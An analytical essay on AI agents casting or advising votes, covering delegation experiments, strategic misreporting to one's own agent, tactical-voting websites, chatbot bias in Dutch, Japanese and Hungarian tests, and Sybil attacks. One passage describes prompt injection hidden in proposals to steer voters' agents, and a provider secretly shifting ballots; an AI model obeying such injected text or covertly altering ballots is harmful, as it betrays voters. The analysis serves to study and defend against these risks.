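*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tests the prediction step on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In an online experiment, 267 people chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Jairo Gudiño-Rosero and his colleagues trained six language models on the choices and demographic details of half the participants. The models then predicted the other half's choices from demographic details alone.

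The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were usually more accurate than a simple assumption that everyone supports whatever their own side's candidate proposes. They could also predict choices between two policies from the same candidate, which that assumption cannot do. But all six models were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education than for those with one, even when the researchers balanced the groups in the training data.

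These predictions rely on demographic details, so two principals with the same details would get the same vote. An agent that had seen its principal's earlier choices might do better, and so might a newer model. An agent that is 77% accurate on pairs would be less accurate if it had to submit a full ranking. To rank three candidates correctly, it would have to get three pairs right, which would happen only about 45% of the time if errors were independent.

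*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; published in *EPJ Data Science* in February 2026) compared errors in individual ballots with errors in the collective result. Six language models and a conventional neural network cast ballots for real voters, using survey data about each person. The study covered the US national elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 and a 2023 participatory budget in the Swiss town of Aarau.

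In the US elections, the AI choices matched the voters' own in 84.5% of cases. In Aarau, where voters had many projects to choose from, the match was 28% for a hypothetical ballot in a survey and 5.7% for the real one. The neural network did slightly better than the language models. Omitting people's stated preferences for types of project reduced the match by 18.1%, more than omitting any other information, so an agent probably learns most by asking about the issue being voted on.

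The winning projects matched much better than the ballots did. The match averaged 69.9% under two proportional rules, including equal shares, which Aarau used. Equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can go only to projects that voter supports. The match under the two rules was 31.6% higher than under the usual method, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out, and 22.8% higher when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

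Collective results can be more accurate than individual ballots because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but errors that mostly favor one option do not fully cancel. Suppose 550 people prefer A and 450 prefer B, and all of them vote through agents.

| Agents' errors | Correct ballots | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five ballots on each side | 80% | 530 | 470 |
| One in five ballots of A's supporters, none of B's | 89% | 440 | 560 |

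The second set of agents is more accurate but elects the wrong candidate, so the uneven accuracy in the Brazilian data is more worrying than the average error.

Much of the collective match in Aarau may reflect the stability of the voting rule rather than the quality of the representation. Majumdar and colleagues report that under equal shares, 84% of the winning projects still won when 80% of the voters abstained. If losing most of the ballots changes the outcome so little, inaccurate ballots will also change it little.

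The researchers also tested whether agents could stand in for people who abstain. They picked out voters who seemed likely to abstain because of low political engagement, poor digital skills or distrust of institutions, removed their ballots, and replaced some of them with AI-generated ones. Under equal shares, agents for up to 94 of 126 low-engagement voters restored up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the full-turnout result than agents for randomly chosen voters did. But all these people had voted, and people who actually abstain may be harder to predict.

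### An agent that votes in online organisations

The largest comparison with real decisions comes from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. These are online organisations whose rules run as programs on a blockchain and whose members usually get one vote per token they hold. Turnout is often below 10% of eligible members, and many proposals are technical, so an agent that reads them is appealing.

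In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tested an agent built on GPT-4o mini on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The agent read each proposal, the forum discussion, similar past proposals, market data and the pattern of votes so far, then picked an option. It chose the winning option in 92.5% of cases, compared with 76.6% for the average regular voter. Without the discussion or the votes so far, it still chose the winning option in 91.7% of cases, so it was not just copying the leading option.

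The breakdown by type of proposal makes the result less impressive.

| Proposal | Number | Human agreement with outcome | Agent agreement with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, proposes a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, proposes a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

The human figures average 88% when weighted by the number of proposals, so most of the agent's 16-point lead depends on how the average is calculated. Most of these votes were also easy to predict. In half of them, the winning option had about 99% of the voting power or more. In the 156 contested votes, where the winning option had at most 60%, the agent picked the winner only 54.2% of the time. On average, its choice in those votes matched that of 67% of the voters, who held only 45% of the tokens, so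 it was closer to the many small holders than to the few large ones.

How often an agent agrees with the outcome of a vote does not show how well it represents someone, because an agent acting for a member who often disagrees with the majority should often vote for the losing side. The agent in this case also did not represent any particular person. Its prompt told it to choose whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth.

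There is much less evidence from live use. Capponi and colleagues mention that several communities are experimenting with AI delegates, and cite a proposal for personalised voting agents at Arbitrum, one of the eight DAOs. Their own results, like those from Brazil and Aarau, come from replaying choices that people had already made.

### Why a principal may lie to her own agent

Suppose agents become accurate, and each one votes as cleverly as possible for its principal. It is tempting to conclude that people can then forget about strategy and simply tell their agents the truth. But the people, the agents and the voting rule together form a new voting rule, which turns reports into a winner. If f is the original rule, R₁, …, Rₙ are the reported rankings and bᵢ is the ballot that agent i casts, the new rule is

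g(R₁, …, Rₙ) = f(b₁, …, bₙ).

Each ballot may depend on what everyone reports to their agents, since agents may negotiate with one another or predict one another's votes. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, under its usual conditions, to g, the function from these reports to the winner. So unless g is dictatorial, in some election a person gains by lying to her own agent.

Take a plurality vote among three people.

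| Voter | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | C > B > A |
| 2 | B > A > C |
| 3 | A > B > C |

Their agents share the reports and by convention all vote for the Condorcet winner if there is one, and for the alphabetically first candidate otherwise. One candidate therefore gets all three votes, so no agent can improve the result by changing its ballot alone. If everyone reports honestly, B beats both rivals by two to one and wins. If voter 3 instead reports A>C>B, C beats B, B beats A and A beats C. There is then no Condorcet winner, so the agents elect A, who is voter 3's favourite, even though her own agent doesn't know her true preferences.

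The known exceptions also apply to voting agents. In a single yes-or-no vote, nobody gains by misreporting their preference to an agent that votes as instructed. Adding chance to the voting rule or limiting the rankings people may report can also help, with the drawbacks described earlier. An agent that infers a person's preferences from her messages and purchases instead of asking her can still be manipulated, because Gibbard's broader theorem covers any action that affects the result. Lying would take more work, though, since she would have to act out a false preference for months.

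Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, found the same incentive in repeated games such as online auctions, where users generally have reason to misreport to their own learning agents. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, calculates how much a principal can gain by misreporting to an agent that responds only to her report. In voting, the most she can gain is the difference in expected value to her between the best ballot that any report could get the agent to cast and the ballot it casts after an honest report. Honesty is therefore her best policy, on average, exactly when an honest report already gets the agent to cast that best ballot.

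This does not contradict Gibbard and Satterthwaite, because a report can be best on average and still turn out badly in a particular election.

### The revelation principle and its limits

Under the revelation principle, a well-known result in economics, any outcome that strategic participants reach in equilibrium under some procedure is also the outcome of a procedure in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. Othman and Sandholm, in *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability*, describe the idea of the proof, which is to give each participant a helper that strategises for them. The helper asks for the participant's true preferences and then does what she would have done herself. She has no reason to lie, because the helper already makes her best move and a lie could only make it choose a different one.

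A voting agent is such a helper in practice, but the proof applies only if the agent has an equilibrium strategy to follow. If every participant had a strategy that was best whatever the others did, reporting honestly to the agents would be too, but Gibbard's broader theorem rules this out for ordinary elections with three or more candidates. If the strategies are best only on average, given shared beliefs about the other voters, honesty is also best only on average. The three-voter example meets neither condition because the agents base their ballots on everyone's reports, so voter 3's lie changes the other agents' votes as well as her own agent's.

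Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) showed in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* that the principle can also fail when participants have limited computing power. In Othman and Sandholm's version of the example from that paper, a procedure picks a team for a manager. The manager gets a benefit of 1 if no two members are friends, and the personnel director gets 2 if any two are. Some managers also want a particular kind of team, which is worth a further 3 to them.

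A truthful procedure has to give a manager with no special wish a team without friends, because he could otherwise get one by claiming to want it. The total benefit is then 1. A manipulable procedure can instead give him a team with friends unless he names a team without any. He still gains by pretending to want such a team, but he first has to find one, which is NP-hard. The total benefit is 1 if he succeeds and 2 if he fails, so this procedure is never worse than the best truthful one, and it is better whenever he cannot find such a team.

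Conitzer (2006) notes in *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation* that the principle is true, but its preconditions do not hold for participants with limited computing power. Capable agents would restore those preconditions. A manager whose agent finds a team without friends gets the truthful result, and the extra benefit disappears. Programs manipulate instant runoff and Borda easily, so a designer should not count on the agents failing. Othman and Sandholm add that a participant who cannot find the best lie may submit a poor one instead of the truth. They also proved that if a procedure always does better when participants miss their best lie, each participant can have a reason to lie under at most one of their possible preferences. They consider this result less discouraging for voting, which has no acceptable truthful rule to fall back on.

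### Whether the agent should vote strategically

Voters can get around a rule that agents must vote sincerely by lying to their agents. In the original seven-voter election, the supporter of C could tell a sincere agent that B is her favourite, and it would cast the strategic ballot for her. Dube proves more generally that a principal has a reason to lie if a restriction keeps her agent from getting her best reachable result when she is honest, but some other report would still get it. In an auction example, the best bid is half of what the item is worth to the principal, but the agent may bid at most 40% of the value she reports, so she reports 125% of the true value to get the bid she wants. Dube imposed a similar cap on language models from five providers, and inflated reports benefited the principal with every one. A sincerity rule for agents may therefore mostly disadvantage people who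 report their preferences honestly.

The case for strategic voting is that the agent works for the principal, and that a sincere agent may lose to strategic ones. However, a strategic ballot depends on more guesses than a sincere one, and agents serving like-minded people may together shift too many votes. The principal seems the right person to choose how the agent votes, within the organiser's rules, but most people will probably accept the provider's default. Sincere voting is the safer default because it needs less information and is easier to check. Leaving the choice to principals does not resolve the ethical concerns, though. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites research in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating.

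An organiser who expects agents to vote strategically can at least choose a voting rule that gives them few opportunities to gain from it. In simulations based on film ratings, François Durand, a researcher at Nokia, found that some group of voters could gain by voting strategically in over 80% of elections under plurality, over 40% under a two-round system, and fewer than 5% under instant runoff and similar rules.

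A principal can check an agent's accuracy by answering some questions herself and comparing her answers with the agent's, but a precise estimate requires many questions. If the agent is right 77% of the time, a test of 20 questions has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and a test of 100 questions still has a margin of about 8 points.

A strategic ballot is harder to check than a sincere one. If a supporter of C finds that her agent voted for B, it may have voted strategically, misread her preferences or served someone else. She can tell these apart only if the agent recorded, before the vote, the ranking it attributed to her and its forecast of the other ballots. She can then correct the ranking, work out whether a sincere ballot would have done worse under the forecast, and compare the forecast with the published totals. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) warn in *Slaying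 the Dragon* that AI decisions are largely opaque and that no person is accountable for them. Such a record would help more with opacity than with accountability.

### Misled agents and shared models

Other people can also influence an agent through what it reads. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* uses material from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom to study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in ordinary text. The injected text can amplify some opinions, suppress others or redirect a group's consensus statement. Its effect depends on how opinion is divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. In a vote, a proposal's author could include instructions to the voters' agents in the proposal and reach all of them at once.

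An attacker could try to sway the DAO-AI agent without hidden instructions by posting many forum comments, because the agent counts how many are favourable and unfavourable. Cutting the agent off from the discussion and the tally might help, although it would still have to read the proposal itself. In Capponi and colleagues' comparison, this changed the agent's choice on only 4% of proposals and hardly affected its agreement with the outcomes.

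When many people rely on one model, they share its mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that language models' choices were more uniform than people's, and warned that using them to assist voters could make collective outcomes more uniform too. *Wisdom from Diversity* reports that carefully weighting the members' answers could reduce but not remove significant biases in groups of only language models. The same method made the biases statistically insignificant in groups that included people.

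Delegation can also concentrate power. Under liquid democracy, voters may pass their votes to someone they trust, who may pass them on again. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that one capable AI agent could collect many people's votes this way. It also cites two experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicts and liquid democracy did worse than having everyone vote.

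A dishonest provider could swing a close election by changing a small share of the ballots it casts. Suppose it votes for 100,000 people in an electorate of a million and moves 2% of their ballots from A to B. That shifts the margin by 4,000 votes. No client could detect this by testing her own agent, because the false ballots would look like ordinary errors. An auditor could ask a random sample of clients how they would have voted and check whether the errors favor one candidate. If the agents also make random errors on 20% of ballots, a sample of about 4,000 clients would usually reveal a bias of this size.

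## Tactical voting advice from websites and chatbots

Most people who use software in an election still cast their own ballots and only ask it for advice. Matching advice recommends the party closest to the user's views, while tactical advice recommends the vote most likely to get her a result she prefers, given how others will probably vote. Under plurality voting, the two can easily differ because the party closest to her views may have no chance of winning.

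Voting advice applications match users with parties. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check*, the Dutch tools StemWijzer and Kieskompas ask users about 30 questions to find the party they agree with most. This doesn't require information about other voters, but tactical advice does. Several campaign groups run websites that give tactical advice in Britain, where each parliamentary seat is filled by plurality.

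### From a poll to a recommendation

A tactical voting site usually starts from a fixed goal, such as keeping one party out. Its operators estimate each candidate's share of the vote in a constituency and recommend the acceptable candidate with the best chance of winning. Supporters of the other acceptable candidates are then meant to switch.

The February 2026 by-election in Gorton and Denton, near Manchester, shows the calculation. Many voters on the left wanted to stop the right-wing party Reform UK. An Opinium poll reported by Byline Times (2026) put the Greens on 30% among those most likely to vote, and Labour and Reform on 28% each. Opinium also found that 66% of Labour and Liberal Democrat voters would probably switch to the Greens if the Greens seemed most likely to beat Reform, but only 41% of Green and Liberal Democrat voters would do the same for Labour. The table applies these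 rates to Labour and Green voters alone.

| Recommendation | Greens | Labour | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Vote Green | 48.5% | 9.5% | 28% |
| Vote Labour | 17.7% | 40.3% | 28% |

Either recommendation would defeat Reform if everyone who was willing followed it, but recommending the Greens leaves more room for error.

The site tactical.vote would normally have recommended Labour, which had won Gorton and Denton in 2024 with about 51%, against 14% for Reform and 13% for the Greens. According to The London Economic, its operators made an exception because governments tend to do badly in by-elections, Labour had fallen 15 points in national polls since 2024, and Labour supporters were more willing to switch. The Greens won with 40.6%, ahead of Reform on 28.7% and Labour on 25.4%, according to UK Parliament's *By-election for the constituency of Gorton and Denton on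 26 February 2026*.

Tactical voting may not have been necessary to stop Reform. The Greens and Labour together took 66% of the vote, so however their supporters had split it, one of the two parties would have had at least 33% and beaten Reform. Voters could not have counted on this beforehand, because the two parties had 58% between them in the poll, and half of that is only one point more than Reform's share.

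### Estimating opinion in a single constituency

Few constituencies have their own polls, because polling is expensive. The traditional substitute is uniform national swing, which adds each party's national gain or loss since the last election to its previous result in the constituency. Since 2017, some sites have used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). Analysts use a large national survey to estimate how different kinds of people vote, then weight these estimates by how many people of each kind live in the constituency.

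Suppose the survey puts the Liberal Democrats on 30% among graduates and 10% among everyone else. Their estimated support is then 22% in a constituency where 60% of voters are graduates and 14% in one where 20% are. Real models use many more categories, along with facts about the constituency such as its past results and unemployment rate.

MRP can detect changes that uniform swing misses, but its results depend on the analyst's choices. *Splitting the Tactical Vote?* (Nicholls and Hayton, 2020) compares three MRP models from the 2017 general election. The models' central estimates for the Conservatives were 304, 355 and 367 seats, and the party won 317.

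### When the sites disagreed

Several sites advised opponents of Brexit on tactical voting in the 2019 general election. Hanretty's *Tactical voting advice sites* reports that getvoting.org and remainunited.org used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), tactical.vote relied on the 2017 results, and peoples-vote.uk combined polling, past results and conversations with candidates. The blogger Jon Worth compared four sites and found that their recommendations differed in 125 of 632 constituencies. Hanretty points out that most sites recommended the same party in most places, and that the disputed seats were mostly hard to call by any method, but those are also the seats where voters most need advice.

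Nicholls and Hayton examine three of them.

| Constituency | 2017 result | Advice in 2019 | 2019 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kensington | Labour 42%, Conservative 42%, Lib Dem 12% | getvoting.org: Lib Dem, later Labour | Conservative 38%, Labour 38%, Lib Dem 21% |
| Finchley and Golders Green | Conservative 47%, Labour 44%, Lib Dem 7% | Three sites: Lib Dem; two undecided | Conservative 43%, Lib Dem 32%, Labour 24% |
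| York Outer | Labour 37%, Lib Dem 10% (Conservatives won) | getvoting.org: Lib Dem, later Labour; by December all five main sites: Labour | Conservative 49%, Labour 31%, Lib Dem 18% |

In Finchley, the sites that chose the Liberal Democrats identified the strongest challenger, although Labour had clearly held that position at the previous election. The Liberal Democrats would have needed just under half of Labour's remaining voters to defeat the Conservatives. In York Outer, even perfect coordination would have produced only roughly a tie.

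The most troubling case is Kensington, where the Conservatives beat the sitting Labour MP by 150 votes. Nicholls and Hayton do not know whether the early recommendation to vote for the Liberal Democrat affected the result, but withdrawing it could not undo every vote or campaigning decision it had already influenced.

In 2024, the campaign group behind getvoting.org waited until postal ballots were arriving before it published its recommendations. Byline Times (2024) reported that tactical voting sites still disagreed in Exmouth, where StopTheTories.vote had withdrawn its Labour recommendation while getvoting.org still urged people to vote Labour. Some projections had the Liberal Democrats as the main challenger there.

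### How much the sites change votes

A site's influence is hard to measure because its operators recommend parties that are already doing well. Hanretty addressed this problem by comparing constituencies where getvoting.org's model put the Liberal Democrats narrowly ahead of the strongest other pro-Remain party with those where it put them narrowly behind. These constituencies should be similar apart from the recommendation. The change in the Liberal Democrat vote share since the previous election was about four and a half percentage points higher where the site had endorsed the party.

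That is a large effect, given that only 6% of respondents to the British Election Study listed tactical voting sites among their sources. The comparison may overstate the effect of one endorsement. Where the Liberal Democrats were narrowly behind, the site generally endorsed their rival, so the gap combines the votes they gained when endorsed with those they lost when a rival was endorsed. Newspapers and parties may also have passed the advice on to people who never visited the site.

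The sites' own estimates are weaker. Best for Britain (2024), the group that runs getvoting.org, calculated that the Conservatives lost 91 seats in 2024 because of tactical voting. In a poll after the election, 80.7% of Labour's voters said the party was their real preference. For each seat Labour was trying to gain, the group counted only that share of Labour's votes and checked whether the Conservatives would have won. In Welwyn Hatfield, this cuts Labour from 41.0% to about 33.1%, so the Conservatives would have won with 33.2%, by less than a tenth of a point. Removing only the 18.7% of Labour voters who said they had voted tactically would have left Labour narrowly ahead.

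The method also assumes that nobody voted tactically for the Conservatives or Reform in these seats, although 7.9% of Conservative voters and 16.5% of Reform voters in the same poll said they had. It estimates the effect of all tactical voting, not the effect of the site alone. Best for Britain concedes that it is nearly impossible to prove that its campaign caused any result.

The Movement Forward, which ran StopTheTories.vote, makes a more plausible claim that it changed the result in Hendon, which Labour won by 15 votes. More than 1,000 people looked up the constituency on the site, so a few in every hundred changing their votes would have been enough. But nobody knows how many did, or how many had planned to vote Labour anyway.

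### One recommendation, thousands of ballots

A single vote is very unlikely to decide a parliamentary constituency, but a few thousand coordinated votes often can. Best for Britain says it aims to help people "to vote as a bloc with other voters". This is coalitional manipulation whenever the switched votes elect a candidate whom the switchers prefer to the one who would have won under sincere voting. It requires no deception, because the site publishes its advice and the voters manipulate sincerely, in Dowding and van Hees's sense.

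The advice can backfire if the estimate is wrong. Suppose sincere voting would give Labour 34%, Reform 32% and the Greens 26%, but a site tells Labour supporters to switch to the Greens because a faulty model shows the Greens as Reform's main challenger. If less than two points of the vote switches, Labour still wins. If more than six points switches, the Greens overtake Reform and win. Between two and six points, Labour falls behind Reform and the Greens do not catch up, so Reform wins, which makes the switch unsafe in Slinko and White's terms.

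Even a correct estimate may not help if voters follow different signals. Nicholls and Hayton compare the problem to a puzzle by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two strangers must meet in New York without communicating. Many people chose the clock at Grand Central Terminal because they expected the other person to think of it too. The equivalent for tactical voters is to support whichever acceptable party did best last time. Nicholls and Hayton argue that a model adds nothing if it points to that same party, and splits the tactical vote if it points to another.

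This argument is probably too pessimistic. It depends on voters knowing the last result, but The Week's *General election* cites a survey in which 52% could name the party that had won locally and only 19% the runner-up. The last result can also be badly out of date. In Gorton and Denton, the Greens came third in 2024 but easily won the by-election after at least two sites had recommended them. However, a by-election attracts far more attention than a single constituency does in a general election, so voters may have found it easier to agree on a candidate.

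Voters also have to trust that the adviser shares their goal. In 2024, Best for Britain recommended Labour in 21 Scottish constituencies where its own poll model put the Scottish National Party (SNP) ahead, and Labour won 20 of them. Someone who only wanted to keep the Conservatives out had no obvious reason to prefer Labour to the SNP in these seats. The group explained that it wanted more pro-European MPs on the government's benches, but a user who looked only at the recommended party could have missed this.

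Parties sometimes imitate neutral advice. Full Fact's *Labour by-election bar chart fails to show poll put them level* reports that Labour published a chart of the Gorton and Denton poll that left out the Greens, who were level with Labour. Labour was also accused of inventing a tactical voting group for a leaflet (JOE, 2026). A misleading chart can lead people to cast insincere ballots that work against their own preferences. Such ballots are mistakes by the voters rather than manipulations, even if the party that misled them benefits.

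### Chatbots that recommend parties

Some voters now ask chatbots how to vote. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) cites a survey before the May 2026 local elections in the United Kingdom in which one voter in seven was open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5% had already done so. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to use one for the October 2025 parliamentary election.

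Before that election, the Dutch data protection authority gave fictitious voter profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, and compared the chatbots' advice with that of StemWijzer and Kieskompas. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports 1,500 profiles in all, but Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report 200 for each party in parliament.

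The chatbots put one of two parties first in over 56% of cases, choosing the far-right PVV in about 30% and the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in about 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). If the profiles were spread evenly over 15 parties, an accurate adviser would have put one of these two first about 13% of the time. One chatbot did so in over 80% of cases, and some parties almost never came first even when a profile matched their positions exactly, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025).

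The same two parties were forecast to win the most seats, so the advice resembles what a tactical adviser might recommend in a contest for a single seat. But the Netherlands elects its parliament by proportional representation, where votes for smaller parties usually still count towards seats. Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, offered the simpler explanation that language models pick a prominent party from the right side of the spectrum because it seems a safe choice.

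The effect on seats would probably be small at present levels of use. Suppose 10% of Dutch voters ask a chatbot for advice and a fifth of them follow it, and that those followers would otherwise have spread their votes evenly over the parties. The two favoured parties would then each gain less than 1% of the national vote, or a little more than one of the 150 seats.

### The Communist Party in Japan

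In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) ran a larger test during the last week of Japan's February 2026 election campaign. They sent 36,300 voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search, and asked for a recommendation of one of eleven parties. Each profile gave the voter's gender, region and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. Most also gave the voter's opinion on one of twelve issues.

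Stated opinions affected the models' recommendations far more than demographics did. When a profile included opposition to amending the constitution, a model was 37–98 percentage points more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, depending on the model. The models seldom chose other left-wing parties, even though these were equally left-leaning on this and several other issues. Miyazaki and Hall found the same pattern in four more powerful models they tested in March.

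When a user states only one opinion and several parties share it, there is not enough information to pick a single best match, so the Communist Party was often a defensible answer to an individual user. But across thousands of answers, the models nearly always chose the same party from those tied, a bias that no user could detect from her own conversation.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sources the models could read. Major Japanese newspapers restrict AI programs' access, while the Communist Party's site, including its newspaper *Akahata*, is fully open. The party's site was among the most cited sources, and the models often classified *Akahata* as news media. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Flash included links in only 0.1% of its answers, so its citations are almost no evidence of which sources it used, and the experiment did not compare the models'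 advice with and without the party's site.

Nothing in the study suggests that the party opened its site to influence chatbots. Now that the finding is public, others may try. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) predicts that political actors will start tailoring their communication to AI systems.

### Advice that ignores who can win

Neither test could show whether chatbots give good tactical advice. The Dutch authority asked chatbots which parties best matched a profile, and Miyazaki and Hall chose the proportional part of the Japanese election to exclude strategic voting.

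*Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, describes a test in Hungary that came closer to tactical voting advice. Researchers gave the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini sets of opinions that exactly copied a party's positions. One prompt asked "Who should I vote for?" and left the system free to consider which parties could win. The researchers repeated each prompt ten times. The table covers the governing party, Fidesz, and its main challenger, Tisza.

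| System | Opinions copied from | Picked that party as the best fit | Mentioned Tisza |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Tisza | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| ChatGPT | Fidesz | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemini | Tisza | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemini | Fidesz | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Half of ChatGPT's answers to the Tisza profile named the Democratic Coalition as the closest match. That party consistently polled too low to have a significant chance of reaching the 5% needed to enter parliament, while Tisza later won a two-thirds majority. A Tisza supporter who followed this advice would have voted for a party she agreed with less and probably wasted her vote.

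Simon writes in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, a summary of the full study, that the answers gave "almost no attention to strategic voting", local contests or possible coalitions. They also often discussed parties that were not standing. Out-of-date information is a likely cause of that error. It is also a serious obstacle to tactical advice, which requires knowing the actual candidates and recent polls.

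The sample was small, with ten answers per cell, and the systems were the free versions available in March 2026. A user who supplied a current poll and asked explicitly for a tactical vote might get much better advice. None of the three studies tested this.

The three studies therefore document error and bias rather than manipulation. The chatbots were not helping users vote insincerely to get a better result, and the researchers found no evidence that a developer or party had arranged the errors. Deliberate influence is possible, however. Erikson mentions a study in which researchers instructed chatbots to argue for a particular party, and some Canadians and Americans changed their voting plans after talking to them.

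### What voters gain from advice

Ordinary voting advice applications mostly attract educated people who already follow politics. A chatbot can explain an unfamiliar term or answer a follow-up question, so it might be more useful to everyone else. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. That doesn't show they learned more, but Miyazaki and Hall also cite work by Yamil Velez, Donald Green and Semra Sevi (2025), who found that chatbots designed for voting advice informed young voters without party ties and seldom swayed them.

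Developers can reduce errors by restricting a chatbot's sources. Wahl.Chat, built for Germany's 2025 election, draws on party manifestos and tells the user when a party has not addressed a question. In the Netherlands, Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop a chatbot whose answers are written by researchers. Both approaches are safer for explaining policies, but neither is enough for tactical advice, because manifestos contain no information about who is likely to win.

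A free tactical voting website gives everyone access to estimates that would otherwise require an expensive poll. This weakens the objection that strategic voting favours the well informed.

### Bans, refusals and standards

Erikson reports that Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving voting advice in March 2026. Erikson considers a complete ban excessive because it also removes the benefits. The Dutch authority wants chatbots to refuse requests for voting advice, much as they refuse to help people make weapons.

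Refusals are difficult to apply consistently. In Hungary, both systems often declined to tell users how to vote, then ranked the parties anyway. In Japan, GPT-5 Mini refused 16% of profiles with a left-leaning opinion and 21% of those with a right-leaning one. The rate was 38% for right-leaning opinions on foreign workers. A voter's access to advice therefore depended partly on her politics. Refusing consistently and linking to a voting advice application would be better than either pattern, although it would not help someone looking for tactical advice.

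Regulators currently have few powers. Answering written questions from the Dutch lower house, the interior minister acknowledged that no Dutch body could act against unreliable AI voting aids (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*, 2026). The questions followed reports that such tools had recommended parties that were not standing in local elections. The minister noted that the European Union's AI Act classes systems used to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings stricter requirements. But an amendment has postponed those requirements until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026) reports that the campaign group Liberties wants the EU to regulate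 chatbots as very large search engines in the meantime.

Erikson prefers independent audits and disclosure of political advertising. Matching advice is straightforward to audit. An auditor can submit profiles that copy each party's positions, as the Dutch and Hungarian researchers did, and count how often the matching party comes first. Profiles that fit several parties equally well would reveal the kind of bias that Miyazaki and Hall found.

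Before an election, no one can verify that tactical voting advice is correct. Best for Britain reports that in 99% of the 184 close seats where it advertised, it had recommended the progressive candidate who finished highest. This figure is not a clean measure of accuracy, because voters who follow a recommendation help make it correct. A better standard would require advisers to publish their estimates, margins of error and goals before the vote. Voters could then see when a race was too close to call, or when the adviser wanted a different result than they did.

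## Fake voters in online polls, petitions and consultations

If an organiser cannot tell who is behind each account, one person can open many accounts and vote with all of them. This is called a false-name attack, or Sybil attack. The attacker doesn't have to persuade thousands of real people to switch their votes, as a tactical voting site does. The attacker usually doesn't need to vote tactically either, because every account can vote for the option they like best.

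### How many accounts it takes

If A leads B by d votes, d + 1 fake votes for B change the result. The table assumes each fake vote costs 50 cents, roughly what an industry group paid per fake comment in a case described below.

| Genuine voters | Genuine result | Fake votes needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 51% to 49% | 201 | $100 |
| 1,000,000 | 51% to 49% | 20,001 | $10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 50.05% to 49.95% | 1,001 | $500 |

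The attacker also needs less information than the manipulators in earlier sections. With two options, an extra vote for B cannot make B lose, so an attacker who is unsure of the margin can buy more votes.

An attacker also has a stronger financial incentive than a single voter. If a voter has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the result, and her preferred result is worth $10,000 to her, her ballot is worth ten cents. In the closest race in the table, an attacker with the same stake spends $500 and gets the full $10,000.

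### Rules that give nobody a reason to vote twice

A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter gains by casting additional votes. Majority rule between two options is strategy-proof but not false-name-proof. Random dictatorship is not false-name-proof either, since a voter with ten accounts in a large electorate is nearly ten times as likely to have one of her ballots drawn.

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified all the voting rules that treat candidates alike and never reward a voter for casting extra votes or for staying away. Every such rule has the same form. With some fixed probability, it ignores the ballots and picks a candidate at random. Otherwise, it draws two candidates at random. If all voters prefer the same one of the two, that candidate wins. If not, a coin flip decides between them.

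In the seven-voter election from the first section, the voters disagree about every pair of candidates, so any of Conitzer's rules would elect each of A, B and C with probability 1/3, as if nobody had voted.

Suppose a rule for choosing between A and B never rewards voting under a second name or staying at home. Let P(x, y) be the chance that A wins with x votes for A and y for B, both at least 1. One more vote for A cannot raise this chance, or a supporter of A would gain by casting it under a second name. It cannot lower the chance either, or a genuine supporter would do better by staying at home. P is therefore the same for every x and, by the same argument, for every y. So P(100, 1) equals P(1, 1), which must be one half if the rule treats A and B alike. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) uses this example of a coin flip after a vote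 of 100 to 1 to show how little such a rule responds to voters.

### When an extra identity costs something

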